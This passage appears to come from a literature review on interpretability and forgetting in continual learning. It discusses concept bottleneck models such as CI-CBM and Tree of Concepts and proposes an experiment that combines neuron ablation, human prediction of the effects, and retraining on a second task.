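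Other recent methods use *concept bottlenecks*, which make a network first predict a set of concepts and then derive its answer from them. *CI-CBM* (2026) applies this design to class-incremental learning. *Tree of Concepts* (2026), which handles medical data that changes over time, takes its concepts from the leaves of a decision tree and keeps them fixed. A separate part of the model links concepts to outcomes and can change when, for example, the same group of patients starts to have different outcomes. Because the tree assigns every patient to a leaf by explicit rules, researchers can check at any time whether the network still predicts the right concept. However, the fixed concepts may not cover a new disease or treatment.

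None of these studies measured neuron specialisation, human understanding and forgetting in the same network. Rymarczyk and colleagues came closest, but their main experiments tested whether explanations stayed the same rather than whether people understood them, and included no neuron ablations. Researchers could test all three by ablating neurons after the first task and asking people to predict the effects from descriptions of those neurons. They would then train the network on a second task and repeat both steps with the original descriptions, alongside the usual accuracy test.
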